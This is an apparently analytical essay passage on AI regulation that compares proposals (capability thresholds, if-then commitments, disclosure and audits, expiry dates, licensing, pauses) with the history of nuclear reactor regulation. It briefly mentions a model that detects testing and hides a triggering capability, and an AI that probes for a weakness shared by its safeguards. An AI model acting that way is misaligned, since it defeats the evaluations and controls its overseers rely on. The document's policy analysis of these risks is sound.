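| Device | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Thresholds that cover only frontier models | Rules that spread to small companies and harmless products |
| Duties that begin when a model reaches a measured capability | New demands based on dangers that officials have only imagined |
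| Disclosure and audits instead of prior approval | A regulator holding up a nearly finished project |
| Expiry dates | Old requirements that survive because nobody removes them |
| Building state capacity first | An ignorant crackdown after an accident |

A threshold confines a law to the few developers whose models might be dangerous, but it is hard to choose one that lasts. A California bill vetoed in 2024 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model, so the limit would have missed the kind of system it was written for. A limit based on the amount of computing can also miss such systems, and it covers more small companies as computing gets cheaper.

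Winter and Bullock would therefore let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition as AI changes. This brings back part of the political problem, because the agency could lower the threshold to cover more developers. Officials who expect blame for accidents will find that easier than raising it. A legislature could reduce this risk by letting the agency exempt more developers on its own but requiring a vote before it covers more.

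Some safety advocates propose conditional rules, sometimes called if-then commitments, that take effect only when a model reaches a specified capability. A law might require tighter security once a model can find large numbers of unknown software flaws, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in 2026. Developers would know the requirement in advance, unlike the utilities that had to tear out finished work when the NRC changed its guidance. If models never became that capable, the rule would cost developers almost nothing.

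The weak point is measurement, because a model that can detect testing may hide the capability that would trigger the rule. Developers also seldom make their best models less capable, so a rule that has been triggered will stay in force unless the law includes a condition for lifting it, such as a proven defence against the danger.

**Disclosure and audits.** A company that only has to report its test results can release its model without waiting for approval, whereas a utility had to pay interest on a finished reactor while it waited for the NRC's permission to run it. Winter and Bullock estimate that the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to email the government once every few months. They would later add independent audits of whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.

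But disclosure requirements can also be used to block projects. The National Environmental Policy Act mainly requires federal agencies to study and publish the effects of their decisions, yet campaigners used it to win the Calvert Cliffs case. The act was powerful because a court could stop a project if the study wasn't good enough. An AI disclosure law could avoid this by punishing a bad report with a fine while letting the release go ahead. Someone who fears an irreversible disaster would find such a law far too weak.

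One proposal is to give AI laws expiry dates. Supporters would then have to win another vote to keep a law, whereas opponents of an ordinary law have to win a vote to repeal it. This would help against the ratchet because legislatures find it hard to pass bills. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 of the bills Congress passed in 2023 became law. But a useful safety rule could also expire just as AI became more dangerous, if legislators failed to renew it.

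Expiry dates also fail when a powerful group benefits from renewal. In 1957 Congress passed a law limiting what nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident. It was supposed to last ten years, but Congress has kept extending it. AI safety rules might also gain supporters who benefit from renewal, including auditors whose income depends on the rules.

Winter and Bullock think that before governments decide what to restrict, they should hire experts, test models themselves and protect employees who report serious dangers. They consider even Britain's funding for its AI Security Institute far too low, though it is about ten times what America gives its counterpart. They argue that officials who understand the technology will be less heavy-handed in an emergency.

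They also answer the objection that an agency given new powers will look for reasons to use them. They write that elected politicians should supervise the agency and that powers to gather information are hard to abuse. This is a reasonable answer for the powers they propose. But the NRC let requirements accumulate despite having plenty of experts, because it had to answer only for accidents. Congress would also have to tell an AI agency to consider the harm caused by delay, as it eventually told the NRC to do.

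The ratchet wasn't quite as relentless as its critics imply. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, complained in *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* (1999) that the NRC had closed 33 of 62 high-priority safety issues since 1984 without requiring anything new. POGO thought this showed that the agency had given in to the industry, but to someone worried about over-regulation, it shows that officials can say no to a new rule, at least once utilities have stopped building. However, removing a requirement is much harder than declining to add one, and the figures don't cover removals.

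Winter and Bullock also defend their approach as the only realistic one, writing that neither an international ban on frontier AI nor a moratorium on data centres had any real chance of becoming law soon in America or Europe. Less than three months later, New York halted construction of large data centres for up to a year. Their approach was meant for a public that didn't care much about AI, and it may be harder to sell to voters who want something stopped.

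### Do advocates want to license AI like reactors?

David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and explained why in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. The proposals reported in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* are about how companies should work, though the article makes him sound like a supporter of reactor-style licensing. Robinson wants companies to copy the redundancy and slow planning of nuclear plants and busy airports, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he blames OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule and says new legislation won't be enough.

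Robinson complains that OpenAI learns by trial and error, which no longer works when an error could be catastrophic. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and monitoring its models better.

Redundancy works well when barriers fail independently. If each of three barriers has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, all three will fail together only once in a million times. But if one cause can defeat them all, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100. Reactor engineers face this problem with earthquakes and floods. The problem is worse with an AI that looks for ways around its restrictions, because it may search for the weakness that the barriers share. AI companies can learn discipline from the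 nuclear industry, but that industry has never had to contain a system that looks for ways around its safeguards.

Extra safeguards can also reduce safety. In *Nuclear Power Regulation* (1987), Nichols and Wildavsky pointed out that every new device in a plant interacts with the others, sometimes in ways that create new dangers, and criticised regulators for adding safety wherever they could. Their warning also applies to measuring an AI company's safety by the number of its procedures.

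Others believe that outside pressure made reactors safer. A person who had worked as a regulator in both industries argued in an online discussion that intense campaigning and public fear of risk had produced heavy and effective regulation, and that nuclear power would be less secure without them. This is plausible, because the public learned about many weaknesses when opponents questioned engineers at hearings, and a regulator is more likely to insist on an expensive repair when people are watching. But the comment is based on one person's experience, and it doesn't show that the extra safety outweighed the harm from the coal that utilities burned instead.

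The same pressure might be more worthwhile with AI, because preventing a reactor accident saves at most tens of thousands of lives, while preventing an AI catastrophe might save everyone. Anyone who accepts Scott Alexander's rule against risking everything can regret what campaigners did to nuclear power and still want AI companies to face equally stubborn campaigners.

The best argument for licences is that a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so an audit after its release may come too late. Winter and Bullock reject licensing that would allow only systems already proven safe, because nobody could supply the proof and development would stop. A less demanding licence could borrow from the reforms of reactor licensing by requiring the regulator to make one decision before the company spends most of its money, to meet a deadline and to consider what would be lost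 by refusing. But the deadline would have to be much shorter than the 18 months that the NRC now has to decide on a new reactor, because an AI model is out of date within a year.

### What the people who want a halt think of nuclear power

PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want development of the most powerful AI to stop, at least until somebody knows how to make it safe. They would accept the nuclear outcome for that AI, so they don't need a rule to avoid it, though this doesn't mean they approve of what happened to reactors.

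Neither group campaigns against nuclear power, and PauseAI doesn't seem to have taken a public position on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written about reactors mainly as examples of dangerous engineering. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the reactor that Enrico Fermi's team built in 1942. The team put it under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground, in the middle of a major city, although the general in charge of the project had tried to have it built elsewhere. The story is about how scientists handle a hazard, not about whether to support nuclear power stations.

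The institute modeled its draft treaty on the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which explicitly protects its members' right to peaceful nuclear energy. It evidently thinks governments can forbid a technology's most dangerous use and permit the rest. With nuclear power, inspectors can look for enriched uranium or a reprocessing plant, but nobody has found an equally clear line between an AI that cures diseases and one that might take over.

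Alexander thinks the world should have built far more reactors, and David Manheim uses the fight against nuclear power as his example of a mistake that safety advocates should avoid. These views are good evidence that they don't fear every new technology, but not that they are right about AI, since a person can judge one danger well and another badly.

Supporters of a halt can use few of the safeguards against rules that only get stricter, because a halt means refusing permission. The most useful one left is to set clear terms for ending the halt. They could name the test that would end it, decide who would judge the results, and set a date for a new vote. But advocates who believe that no test will be reliable for decades have little reason to agree to these terms.

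People who want modest rules and people who want a halt will often support the same bill. Winter and Bullock encourage this, telling readers who favour stricter policies to back theirs while continuing to push for more. That is sensible coalition politics, but the nuclear precedent is worrying. The Sierra Club's Michael McCloskey wanted reactor safety rules partly because they would raise the industry's costs. A law meant to stay modest needs its limits written into the text, because some of the people who vote for it will hope it is expanded.
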